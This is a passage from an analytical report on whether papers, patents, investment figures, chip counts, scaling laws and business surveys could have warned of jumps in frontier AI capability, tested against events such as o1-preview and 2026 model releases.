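Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. In the United States, an applicant who isn't seeking protection abroad can ask the office not to publish the application until it grants the patent. Journals often take most of a year to review and publish an article. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, appear within days.

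Suppose OpenAI had submitted the method behind o1 by all of these routes on 12 September 2024, the day it released o1-preview. The table is based on assumed delays of nine months for the journal and 26 months for the patent grant, though both vary a great deal.

| Route | First public | First counted in the AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | September 2024 | 2026 edition |
| Journal article | June 2025 | 2027 edition |
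| Patent application | March 2026 | Not counted |
| Patent grant | November 2026 | 2028 edition |

The last column assumes that the AI Index's current lag continues. In the 2026 edition, the series for papers and patents both end in 2024. That edition includes data collected in February 2026, so it came out at least 17 months after o1-preview. Preprints are public almost at once, but the annual totals that include them come out much later.

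OpenAI would have had to file a patent application by 12 March 2023, two days before it released GPT-4, for the application to be public when o1-preview came out. The equivalent deadline was October 2024 for Mythos Preview and March 2025 for GPT-6 Astra. A company might file that early on a basic idea, but it is much less likely to have worked out by then everything that made the finished model unusual.

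### Whether the counts moved before the jumps

The newest annual counts of papers and patents covered 2024 at the latest when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. This was still true when the mathematics results arrived in June and when OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September. In 2024, both papers and patents grew more slowly than they had on average in earlier years. The 2024 totals would therefore not have triggered an alarm for unusually fast growth, set in the manner of Kaminsky and colleagues, before any of these gains.

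The slowdown in papers may not be real. The number of papers in OpenAlex fell in 2024, but the OECD attributes the drop mostly to one-off processing changes and temporary gaps in the sources. Such a break in the series can cause false alarm or false comfort even when research activity has not changed.

A rise in patent grants is the one apparent warning of reasoning models, but it is very weak evidence that patent grants can warn of anything, because nobody has described a route from those patents to OpenAI's models. In April 2024, five months before o1-preview, that year's AI Index reported that AI patent grants had risen by 62.7% in 2022, enough to cross many reasonable thresholds. Patent offices often take two years or more to examine an application, so many of the inventions dated from 2020 or earlier. Most of the patents were Chinese.

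Splitting the totals by topic helps a little. Papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, reached about 34,000 in 2024 after several years of sharp growth. However, a series that grows sharply every year would give a constant warning. Stanford HAI also has a topic called "logic and reasoning", with about 11,500 papers, but its classifier could just as easily put a paper on reasoning models under machine learning or language processing, or under several topics at once.

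### Why the totals miss frontier research

Most AI papers come from outside the companies that build frontier models. Academic researchers produced 68% of AI papers with a known sector in 2024, and industry produced 11.5%. Yet industry built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, and universities built one. Industry also accounted for only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 for 2022.

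Companies also disclose less about the models themselves. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) several of the most resource-intensive models have, how much data they were trained on or how long the training took.

A company has a good reason not to patent a training method, because secrecy may protect the method better. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The owner can spot a copy of a visible part of a product, but a rival that copies a training method uses it inside its own data centre, where the owner can't see it. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) acknowledges secrecy as one reason why patents don't cover all inventions.

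A drop in publishing can itself be a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The fall in industry's most-cited papers might look similar, but companies also stop publishing to keep ideas from competitors. The 2024 figure came out only in 2026, and the list of most-cited papers can still change as citations accumulate.

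Simple counts also give every item the same weight. A paper that introduces a new way of training frontier models adds one to a total of 258,000, and so does a paper that applies an old method to crop diseases. The OECD tries to correct for this by sorting papers into low, medium and high quality. It divides a paper's citations by the number of years since publication plus one, and rates any result above 0.946 as high. By that rule, a 2024 paper needs only three citations by 2026 to be in the same category as a paper with thousands. A stricter threshold would separate them better, but citations take time to accumulate, and most AI patents receive their first only after two to three years.

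Many of the patents are for applications of AI. Stanford HAI describes three: a system for dividing computing resources among online services, one for mapping natural hazards, and a headset display that reconstructs a scene from its cameras. These examples are hand-picked, but none would make a general-purpose model more capable. If a frontier company went from 100 to 200 patents a year, the world total would rise by less than 0.1%.

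### Predicting improvement rates from patent networks

The best evidence that patents do contain information about technical progress comes from Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues. They start from the observation that many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. If a technology's performance was *q₀* at time *t₀*, its performance *q* at a later time *t* is

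*q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))*

The constant *k* is the improvement rate. For solar panels, measured in watts per dollar, it was 0.095, or about 10% a year. For optical telecommunications, it was 0.651, or about 92% a year.

Benson and Magee tested whether patents could distinguish fast-improving technologies from slow ones. They measured the improvement rate, *k*, for 28 technologies and compared it with ten features of the corresponding US patents. The number of patents correlated only weakly with *k*. Benson and Magee's *Correction* (2016) gives the correlation as 0.38, so patent counts explain about 14% of the variation. A measure that gives more weight to patents that are both important and quickly taken up by later inventors had a much stronger correlation, 0.76.

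*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) improved on this by measuring each patent's position in the whole US citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it, linking older inventions to newer ones. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, so the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomised versions of the network, then ranked it against patents from the same year. They scored each technology by the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite. An analyst can calculate this as soon as a patent appears, without waiting years for others to cite it.

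To check the method, they repeatedly fitted it to a random half of 30 technologies and used it to predict the improvement rates of the other half. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in the rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) then extended the method to 1,757 technologies, which cover almost the whole US patent system. The number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimated rates. Patents therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about progress, but a government that only counts them misses most of it.

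The estimates for individual technologies are rough. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list observed and estimated rates, and 21 of the 30 estimates are within a factor of two of the observed rate. Electronic computation, the technology on the list closest to AI, had an observed *k* of 0.33 and an estimated *k* of 1.02. Over ten years, the observed rate multiplies performance by 27 and the estimated rate by about 27,000.

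Genome sequencing is a more instructive miss because it later had a jump. Its observed rate of improvement, from data ending in 2004, was 0.293, and the patent estimate was 0.124. At those rates, sequencing per dollar would improve by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 in four years. But between late 2007 and late 2011, new machines cut the cost of sequencing a human genome from about $7 million to less than $10,000, a factor of several hundred. The low estimate used patents up to 2015, so the method missed the jump even with patents from the four years after it.

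The formula could not have given warning of a capability jump, because its constant *k* produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a jump is a departure from that line. The patents are used to estimate the line's slope, so even a perfect estimate of *k* would give no warning of when progress would leave the trend.

Officials could still use the method's estimates to decide which AI technologies to monitor more closely, or as a baseline where nobody has good performance data. But the patents Singh and colleagues studied also end in 2015, two years before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A new estimate would depend on what frontier companies choose to patent.

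### Forecasting which research areas will grow

Other researchers have tried to spot new fields before they become large. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies* (2012) describes each patent by how often patents in other categories cite it, then groups patents with similar patterns. In a test on past data, this method "predicted" a technology class that the US patent office later created. That is one success, with no count of false alarms, and the predicted event was the office's decision to reorganise its categories.

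The US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a much larger effort called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) from 2011 to 2017. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes the problem as identifying new technical capabilities without slow work by experts in each field. The researchers wanted forecasts two to five years ahead from papers and patents in English and Chinese.

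They struggled to agree on what counted as success and borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. Good three-day forecasts of major storms are right about one time in three and predict about half of the storms that occur. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) applied the same standard to forecasts of research growth. Murdick had been FUSE's first manager.

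Klavans and colleagues sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters, using the citations between them. They called a cluster's growth exceptional if its share of all papers rose by more than 8% a year over the next three years, measured from its previous peak. They forecast this growth from how recently the cluster had peaked, how new its papers were, whether its authors had begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers were in leading journals.

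They met the storm standard in six of nine broad fields, and computing was among the best. A 2014 forecast, which used only information available at the time, covered 3,261 computing clusters, of which 172 went on to grow exceptionally. It caught 64.5% of those 172, and 43% of its alarms were correct. That implies a false alarm rate of about 5% and a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.07, much better than the 0.25 of Berg and Pattillo's best currency indicator. If an indicator of capability jumps were that good, about 60% of its alarms would be correct at the odds in the invented AI example.

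However, Klavans and colleagues forecast growth in papers, and such forecasts can be right while missing the most important development in AI. Eight of the ten computing clusters they ranked highest in 2014 did grow exceptionally, including software-defined networks, the internet of things and event detection on Twitter. None of the ten was about deep learning, although AlexNet had shown how powerful deep learning was two years earlier.

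Their top ten for AI in 2018 raises the same doubt. The list includes generative adversarial networks (an earlier method of generating images), image captioning and hate speech detection, but no cluster on large language models. The nearest is "few-shot learning", a cluster of only 53 papers on learning from a handful of examples. Two years later OpenAI announced GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The label could have helped a curious official decide where to look, but the forecast did not cover the size of the models, which was the main thing OpenAI had changed.

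Klavans and colleagues also say that such models are not designed to forecast less than two years ahead, because of publication delays. Two years is a long horizon for warning of a jump that may take a few months.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) regularly used a related forecasting model in its Map of Science, an online tool with about 92,000 research clusters. The model was much less accurate there. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to have extreme growth. Fewer than 9% of all clusters in CSET's data grow that fast, so if the share was close to 9%, the model did barely better than picking clusters at random.

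CSET has since replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features, and reports large improvements in tests. The tests used a fifth of the clusters, which CSET had kept out of training, but these cover the same years as the training clusters. The tests therefore don't show how well the network will predict growth in later years, where the old model failed.

The clusters also change slowly. According to ETO's *Documentation*, CSET last redrew them in summer 2025 and adds new papers to existing clusters between redrawings. Papers less than 1,000 days old at the time did not shape the clusters, so the present map reflects the structure of research up to about autumn 2022, roughly when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A field that has appeared since then would be spread across older clusters.

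### Counting papers and reading them

Someone who read the right papers would have had a better chance of foreseeing reasoning models than someone who counted all of them. Researchers had published most of the basic ideas before September 2024:

- In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a model write many solutions and a second model choose the best. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.
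- In January 2022 Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when examples prompt them to write out their working, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.
- In March 2022 Zelikman and colleagues, in *STaR*, trained a model on its own worked solutions, keeping those that reached the right answer.
- In February 2024 DeepSeek, in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1.
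- In August 2024 Snell and colleagues found that extra computing time while answering could let a small model beat one 14 times its size on some problems.

These papers were all public as preprints between five weeks and almost three years before o1-preview. They also meet the known-mechanism condition, because each describes something that makes models better at solving problems. Together they outline how to make a reasoning model by letting it write out its thinking, checking its answers automatically, rewarding it for correct ones and giving it more time.

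A reader would have had to see that these separate results fitted together and judge that they would keep working when a company spent far more on them. The papers mostly covered mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check, and it wasn't obvious how far the gains would extend to other kinds of problems. The papers also gave no date. To predict one, the reader would have needed to know what OpenAI was training and at what scale.

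Hindsight makes the task look easier than it was. Researchers were publishing more than 600 AI papers a day, and many of the other ideas looked promising too. Some papers proposed designs to replace the transformer, and others had several models debate an answer. A reader who had warned about every idea with early results as good as these would probably have given many false warnings. We can't calculate how many, because few people wrote down dated predictions of which methods would produce a jump.

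OpenAI researchers wrote one of the papers on that list. In May 2023 some of them, with other colleagues, published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which describes rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning. OpenAI later released o1 without explaining its training in detail. In January 2025, four months after the release of o1-preview, DeepSeek published the first full account of training a comparable model.

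## Investment, computing power and energy

A company needs a lot of money, computer chips and electricity before it can start training a frontier model. Figures on these inputs look more promising as warnings than counts of papers and patents do. Much of the money goes to the few companies that train frontier models, and researchers have measured how extra computing power improves a model.

### Venture capital and company spending

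Venture capital is money that investors give young private companies in return for shares. The OECD publishes data on venture capital for AI firms from 2012 to 2025, using records from the financial data company Preqin. The data help a government see whether its start-ups can raise money. They have large gaps as a guide to frontier AI, because some companies, such as Google, pay for research from their own profits. DeepSeek got its money from its founder's hedge fund, so analysts had no venture deal to notice before it released its R1 model.

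Investment also tends to follow a success. OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, about three weeks after it released o1-preview.

Company accounts cover the biggest spenders better. Companies listed on US stock exchanges report every quarter how much they spend on property and equipment, including data centres and servers. These reports usually come out within weeks of the quarter's end, so they are among the fastest figures on AI investment. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts total spending of this kind by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion in 2025, or 1.31% of US GDP.

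Official spending totals are an imprecise measure of AI investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve guide to public data on AI, points out that the totals include spending unrelated to AI. They can also miss data centres that companies lease instead of building, and leasing is becoming more common.

### National accounts

National accounts, the statistics behind GDP, have no separate line for AI. Soto and colleagues suggest combining two official US series with the company figures. The Census Bureau estimates spending on data-centre construction every month, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, estimates business purchases of computers every quarter. The construction series leaves out equipment, which accounts for most of a data centre's value, and the computer series includes ordinary office computers.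 To isolate AI, analysts can extend the pre-2023 trend and attribute any spending above it to AI. This method becomes less reliable each year because other changes also move spending away from the old trend.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used a similar baseline to estimate how much the data-centre boom has added to the US economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment rose above its 2015–2022 trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess was 1.3% of GDP. Furman fed that excess into the Federal Reserve's public economic model. In the simulation, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom was included.

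The effect is small mainly because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If an American company imports servers for $100 million, investment and imports both rise by $100 million and GDP doesn't change. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports.

Furman stresses that this is the result of one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Still, an official who followed only GDP would barely have noticed one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, let alone what the new data centres made possible.

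Estimates of AI's contribution to growth also depend heavily on the method of calculation. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's finding that US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing technology. That calculation apparently removed the investment without removing the associated imports. Revisions to the data add more uncertainty. When BEA updated its figures for the third quarter of 2026, both AI-related investment and AI-related imports rose. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that the two had roughly equal and opposite effects on growth.

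In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economic activity. Under this standard, AI systems belong to the same class as computer software, but countries should show them separately within that class. The first national estimates of AI investment are expected no later than 2029 or 2030, according to *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025).

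Even then, the accounts will mostly record what AI cost. When a company makes software for its own use, statisticians usually value it by adding a mark-up to its production costs. Suppose two companies each spend $500 million on training a model, and one has found a much better method. Its model may be far more capable, but statisticians would value the two about equally. The new rules also assign the cost of producing training data to a separate class.

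Researchers writing for the think tank Brookings warn that the national accounts may understate investment in AI because they treat much of the spending on it as a running cost. The researchers cite an earlier estimate that US businesses were spending about $800 billion a year on uncounted intangible assets as of 2003.

Statistics offices can also lose detail when they shorten a survey. In 2025 the US Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about capital spending on software in its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which covers about 350,000 companies. The Foundation for American Innovation objected in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) that software-based AI was one of the fastest-growing parts of business investment, and asked for a question on AI spending too. The bureau dropped the software item, saying that stakeholders no longer needed it, but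 added one question on AI expenses, according to its *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES*. The revised survey is approved until the end of March 2029 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Information Collection Request*, 2026).

The new question should help economists, because other surveys mostly ask whether a company uses AI, not how much it pays. But its results will be slow to arrive. The survey's 2024 results came out in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases Second Annual Integrated Economic Survey, Profiling 350,000 U.S. Businesses* (2026). With the same delay, the first answers on AI, which cover 2025, would appear in September 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation also expects companies to find it harder to separate AI from other software as suppliers build AI into existing products.

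### The OECD's estimate of AI investment

Fonteneau and colleagues didn't wait for the new accounts. They estimated AI investment in the European Union by taking total spending in ten categories and multiplying each total by the share they assumed went to AI, which they call an AI intensity coefficient:

*AI investment = total spending × AI intensity coefficient*

If a country spends €10 billion on computer hardware and has one AI patent for every five patents in information and communication technology (ICT), the method counts €2 billion of the hardware as AI investment. Other categories use other shares:

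| Spending | Share assumed to go to AI |
|---|---|
| Hardware, software and telecoms equipment | AI patents ÷ ICT patents |
| Research and development | Average of AI's share of patents and its share of publications |
| Pay of ICT specialists | University places on courses with AI content ÷ ICT specialists with degrees |
| Pay of university teachers | AI courses ÷ all courses |
| Corporate training, organisation, brands and design | AI patents ÷ all patents |

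The total for 2023 was €257 billion (range €220–294 billion). Skills made up 41% of it and research and development 13%.

The method has the weaknesses of patent counts and some others. In at least one country the ratio of AI patents to ICT patents is 1.33, because the two definitions differ. Taken literally, this ratio means that the country spent more on AI equipment than on all equipment. The method also estimates zero AI investment for a country with no AI patents, in the categories that depend on them. The researchers estimated the number of courses in each country by multiplying the number of universities by 200.

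The age of the patent data matters most for warning of jumps in capability. The newest patent shares are from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If European companies had moved half their hardware budgets to AI in 2023, the estimate for hardware would have changed only if total hardware spending had also changed.

Definitions also affect investment estimates more than growth does. An earlier European Commission project, AI Watch, put AI investment in the EU at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. The OECD figure for 2023 is at least 16 times as high. AI Watch found growth of 20% to 28% in the latest year, and even three years at 28% would only have doubled its estimate, so most of the difference must come from what the two studies count.

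Fonteneau and colleagues describe their results as broad estimates and explain their assumptions in detail. The estimates may help a ministry compare its country's spending on skills or equipment with its neighbours'. But they came out in September 2025, about 20 months after the end of the year they cover, and their range of €74 billion is so wide that a large change at a frontier company could go unnoticed.

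### Counting chips and power

The OECD measures computing power by location. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) count the cloud regions that major providers operate in each economy. A cloud region is a physical hub whose computing power customers can rent over the internet. The researchers use public information to find these hubs, add up their AI capabilities by location, and sort economies by how much computing power is available in each.

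This is useful to a government that worries about depending on other countries' infrastructure. However, the number of regions doesn't show how many chips each one holds, and it covers only public cloud, not the clusters that companies build to train their own models. A frontier company could double the size of its training runs without adding a region. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count also ignores their size.

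Epoch AI uses revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips the main designers have sold, then expresses the total in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. By its estimates, which Stanford HAI also publishes, the world total was about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures track computing power much more closely than a count of cloud regions does, though Stanford HAI cautions that they show broad trends, not exact numbers.

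Epoch's estimate of data-centre power is based on the same chip sales. The chips' rated power comes to about 11.8 gigawatts, which Epoch multiplies by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. This gives 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. Any error in the sales figures carries over to the power estimate, so the estimate isn't independent evidence of growth. Growth in power capacity also understates growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the chips' computing capacity grew 3.3-fold and power capacity grew 2.7-fold.

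World totals don't show how large any one training run is, so Epoch estimates training compute model by model. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 60 days, do about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is ten times Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch can also calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data.

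When neither is possible, Epoch can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. Such an estimate can't be used to predict capability, because it is itself derived from capability. This problem is becoming more important as frontier companies disclose less about their models.

### The case for inputs as leading indicators

Large data centres often take years to plan and build, so construction today gives some idea of how much computing power companies will have later. Soto and colleagues call the Census Bureau's construction series a leading indicator of companies' expected computing demand, because data centres must be built before servers can be installed. They also suggest watching Korean export prices for memory chips, since two Korean companies supply about 70% of the main type of computer memory worldwide.

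Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. If that is roughly right, companies will be able to afford much larger training runs for years to come.

Scaling laws connect those runs to performance. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss falls in a regular way as compute increases, provided the model and its training data also grow in suitable proportions. The simplest version of the law is

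*L = a × C^(−b)*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that *b* was about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00. A tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 11%, to 1.78, raising the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token from 13.5% to 16.8%. Another 11% reduction would take another tenfold increase, and halving the original loss would take about a million times the original compute. Later versions of the law add a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly.

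If the largest training runs grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's chips, a tenfold increase would take just under two years. An official with good data on chips could therefore forecast the size of future runs and, approximately, their loss. Companies make similar forecasts before they commit billions of dollars to a run. Counts of papers and patents have no link to loss that is as well measured.

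### Where the link from spending to capability breaks

The scaling law predicts loss, but nobody has a formula that turns loss into a list of abilities. If the probability of the correct token rises from 13.5% to 16.8%, we still can't tell whether the model can break into a company's network. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and skills such as finding software flaws affect only a tiny part of it. Loss correlates reasonably well with useful abilities in general (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but models have sometimes gained abilities that nobody predicted. On long tasks like the 32-step cyber range, even a smooth gain in skill can cause a sudden jump in results.

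Better algorithms can also replace spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they make models about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company could do as much with the same budget after two years as it could previously have done with nine times the compute, without any change in investment statistics.

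Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, which has about 32 billion parameters and matches Grok 4, with about 3 trillion, on several benchmarks. Its developers put much of their effort into selecting and cleaning the training data. Stanford HAI may be overstating the similarity, since its chart for one mathematics test gives 78% for Olmo 3 and 93% for Grok 4. But that gap is small given that Grok 4 is more than ninety times larger.

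Another gap is that the basic scaling law doesn't cover training done after pretraining. DeepSeek used this kind of training to turn V3 into R1 with less than a fifth more compute. Companies can also raise a model's capability after training by letting it spend more computing time on each answer.

Totals don't show how the chips are used, either. Carollo and colleagues explain that AI companies use data centres for research experiments, for training, and for answering customers' requests. A data centre full of new chips may be training a much larger frontier model or serving more customers. Even a very large training run uses a small share of total capacity. Training Grok 3 took more than 100 megawatts, about 0.3% of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

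Gains in capability can also drive investment. Soto and colleagues describe a sequence for technologies that affect the whole economy, in which better capabilities and lower costs come first and broad investment follows. A surge in spending may therefore reflect investors' reaction to the last jump in capability and contain little information about the next one.

The most practical difficulty is that spending keeps rising. Data-centre investment has been above Furman's baseline since mid-2024, so an alarm that sounded whenever investment exceeded that baseline would have been on for more than two years. Its noise-to-signal ratio over that time would have been 1, which makes it useless as a warning.

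### Testing investment and compute against the jumps

An alarm for unusually fast growth, modelled on the method of Kaminsky and colleagues, would avoid that problem. Epoch's chip estimates are the best series to test it on. The table's last column compares each quarter's capacity with capacity a year earlier.

| Quarter | Chip capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
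| Second quarter 2023 | 0.64 | 5.3-fold |
| Fourth quarter 2023 | 1.57 | 5.6-fold |
| Second quarter 2024 | 3.62 | 5.7-fold |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6.88 | 4.4-fold |
| Second quarter 2025 | 12.64 | 3.5-fold |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 17.07 | 2.5-fold |

Growth was about as fast before the release of o1-preview in September 2024 as it had been a year earlier. It then slowed throughout the period before the cyber and mathematics gains of 2026. An alarm set for unusually fast growth would not have gone off before those gains, and a rule that treated slow growth as a sign of safety might have reassured people at the wrong time.

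The slowdown is partly an artefact of the data. The data include some chip designers only from 2024, which exaggerates growth that year. The last quarter is probably incomplete, since Nvidia's total rises by only 7%, compared with 29% the quarter before. Stanford HAI published these estimates in 2026, and an analyst in 2024 would have had fewer and rougher ones.

Data-centre investment gave little usable warning of reasoning models, although it rose above its old trend in mid-2024, shortly before the release of o1-preview. BEA publishes its first estimates about a month after each quarter ends, so the third-quarter figures came out at the end of October, after the release. The second-quarter figures were available in July, but one quarter above trend could easily have been noise. The link between investment and reasoning models is also weak, because the clearest new ingredient in those models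 was a training method.

Investment figures were available before the gains in cyber capability. On 3 April 2026, four days before Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, the Federal Reserve reported capital spending of $412 billion for the previous year. On 17 July, seven weeks before OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Soto and colleagues wrote that investment "continues to boom". Both statements were accurate, but similar ones would have been accurate in almost any month since mid-2024, and neither contained any information about hacking.

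A forecast based on compute could have fallen far short of what happened in mathematics, where 32 of the 100 leading open problems were solved in half a year. If training runs grew in line with the world's chips, at 3.3-fold a year, they would have grown about 1.8-fold in that time. By the basic scaling law, that reduces the loss by about 3%, and nobody could have predicted from this that so many problems would be solved.

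By 2024, data on investment, computing power and energy gave officials good reason to expect that companies would be able to train much larger models within two years, and to prepare for more capable AI in general. Officials couldn't tell from these data which abilities would jump or when.

### Regulation built on pretraining

Laws on frontier AI have relied on the same link between compute and capability. Caputo argued in January 2025 that nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. This assumption was convenient for regulators because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so they could work out which few companies to watch. They could also use scaling laws to predict roughly what each new model would be able to do. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute follow naturally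 from this assumption.

Caputo thought the assumption might be failing. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good training data. One estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens, while leading models used about 15 trillion. Caputo used the term "pretraining frontier" for the limit of what companies could achieve by scaling up pretraining alone. If companies passed it with other methods, such as reasoning, capabilities could keep rising while the size of pretraining runs became a much poorer guide to them. More companies might also be able to reach the frontier, and it would then be harder to know which ones to watch. Caputo recommended more transparency and attention to other inputs, including data, new algorithms and the compute that models use when answering.

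The central argument has held up well. DeepSeek released R1 the same month, and later reasoning models confirmed that companies could make large gains without a matching increase in pretraining. Pretraining has not ended, though Caputo thought it likely would. Companies have kept building larger data centres, and METR calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, which suggests that pretraining has sped up.

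More chips alone can't plausibly explain that revival, so it doesn't make compute a better warning figure. Under the basic scaling law, a company whose training compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year would have to increase it more than 4,000-fold a year to make the loss fall seven times faster. Furman's investment figures for 2026 show no increase close to that size.

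## Surveys of AI use, labour statistics and incident counts

Figures on AI use, its effects on jobs and its failures mostly lag behind AI capability, however well statisticians collect them. They have other uses, and one set of figures is published about as fast as official statistics ever are.

### A survey that reports every two weeks

The US Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey once every 12 weeks for a year. The form takes about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Businesses report whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it within six months.

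Answering the survey is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the number of responses at about 20,000 per round, or one in ten of the businesses asked. The Census Bureau compensates by giving more weight to firms from groups that respond less. If 100 firms in a group receive the form and five reply, each reply counts for 20. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) defines these groups by state, industry and size. The weights can't correct for differences within a group, for example if firms that use AI are more willing to fill in online forms.

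The bureau publishes its results quickly. For the fortnight that ended on 4 October 2026, it collected answers from 5 to 18 October and published them on 22 October, 18 days after the fortnight ended. The AI Index's figures on papers and patents came out more than a year after the period they covered.

Even so, the survey gave no sign of the April 2026 advance in cyber capability. Between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI in every round from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, compiles the bureau's full series, which can be compared with two of the test dates. The publication dates below assume the usual 18-day lag.

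| Event | Latest figure published before it | Figure for the fortnight of the event | Date of that figure's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 18.9% | 19.8% | 7 May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 22.4% | 23.8% | 24 September 2026 |

Neither of the figures available beforehand was unusual. Each was 0.6 or 0.7 points higher than the previous one, a difference that chance alone can produce with 20,000 responses.

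The two largest rises, of 1.1 points each, came out in early June and mid-July. The July rise can't have reflected use of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled seven weeks later, in September, because businesses were reporting what they had used in June. The timing alone therefore doesn't make the rise a warning of that model.

Use grew faster after April. It rose by 2.6 points in the 20 weeks to 19 April and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks, so the weekly pace increased by about half. Better models may have caused some of the increase, as one would expect of a lagging indicator, but the survey can't separate their effect from those of lower prices, new products or fashion.

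The yes-or-no question also limits what the survey can detect, because the figure changes only when a firm starts or stops using AI. An accountancy firm that replaces a weak chatbot with an agent able to do a day's work answers yes both before and after the change. The bureau collected more detail through extra questions asked from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that analyses the answers, finds that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. This measures how widely a firm uses AI, not what the AI can do.

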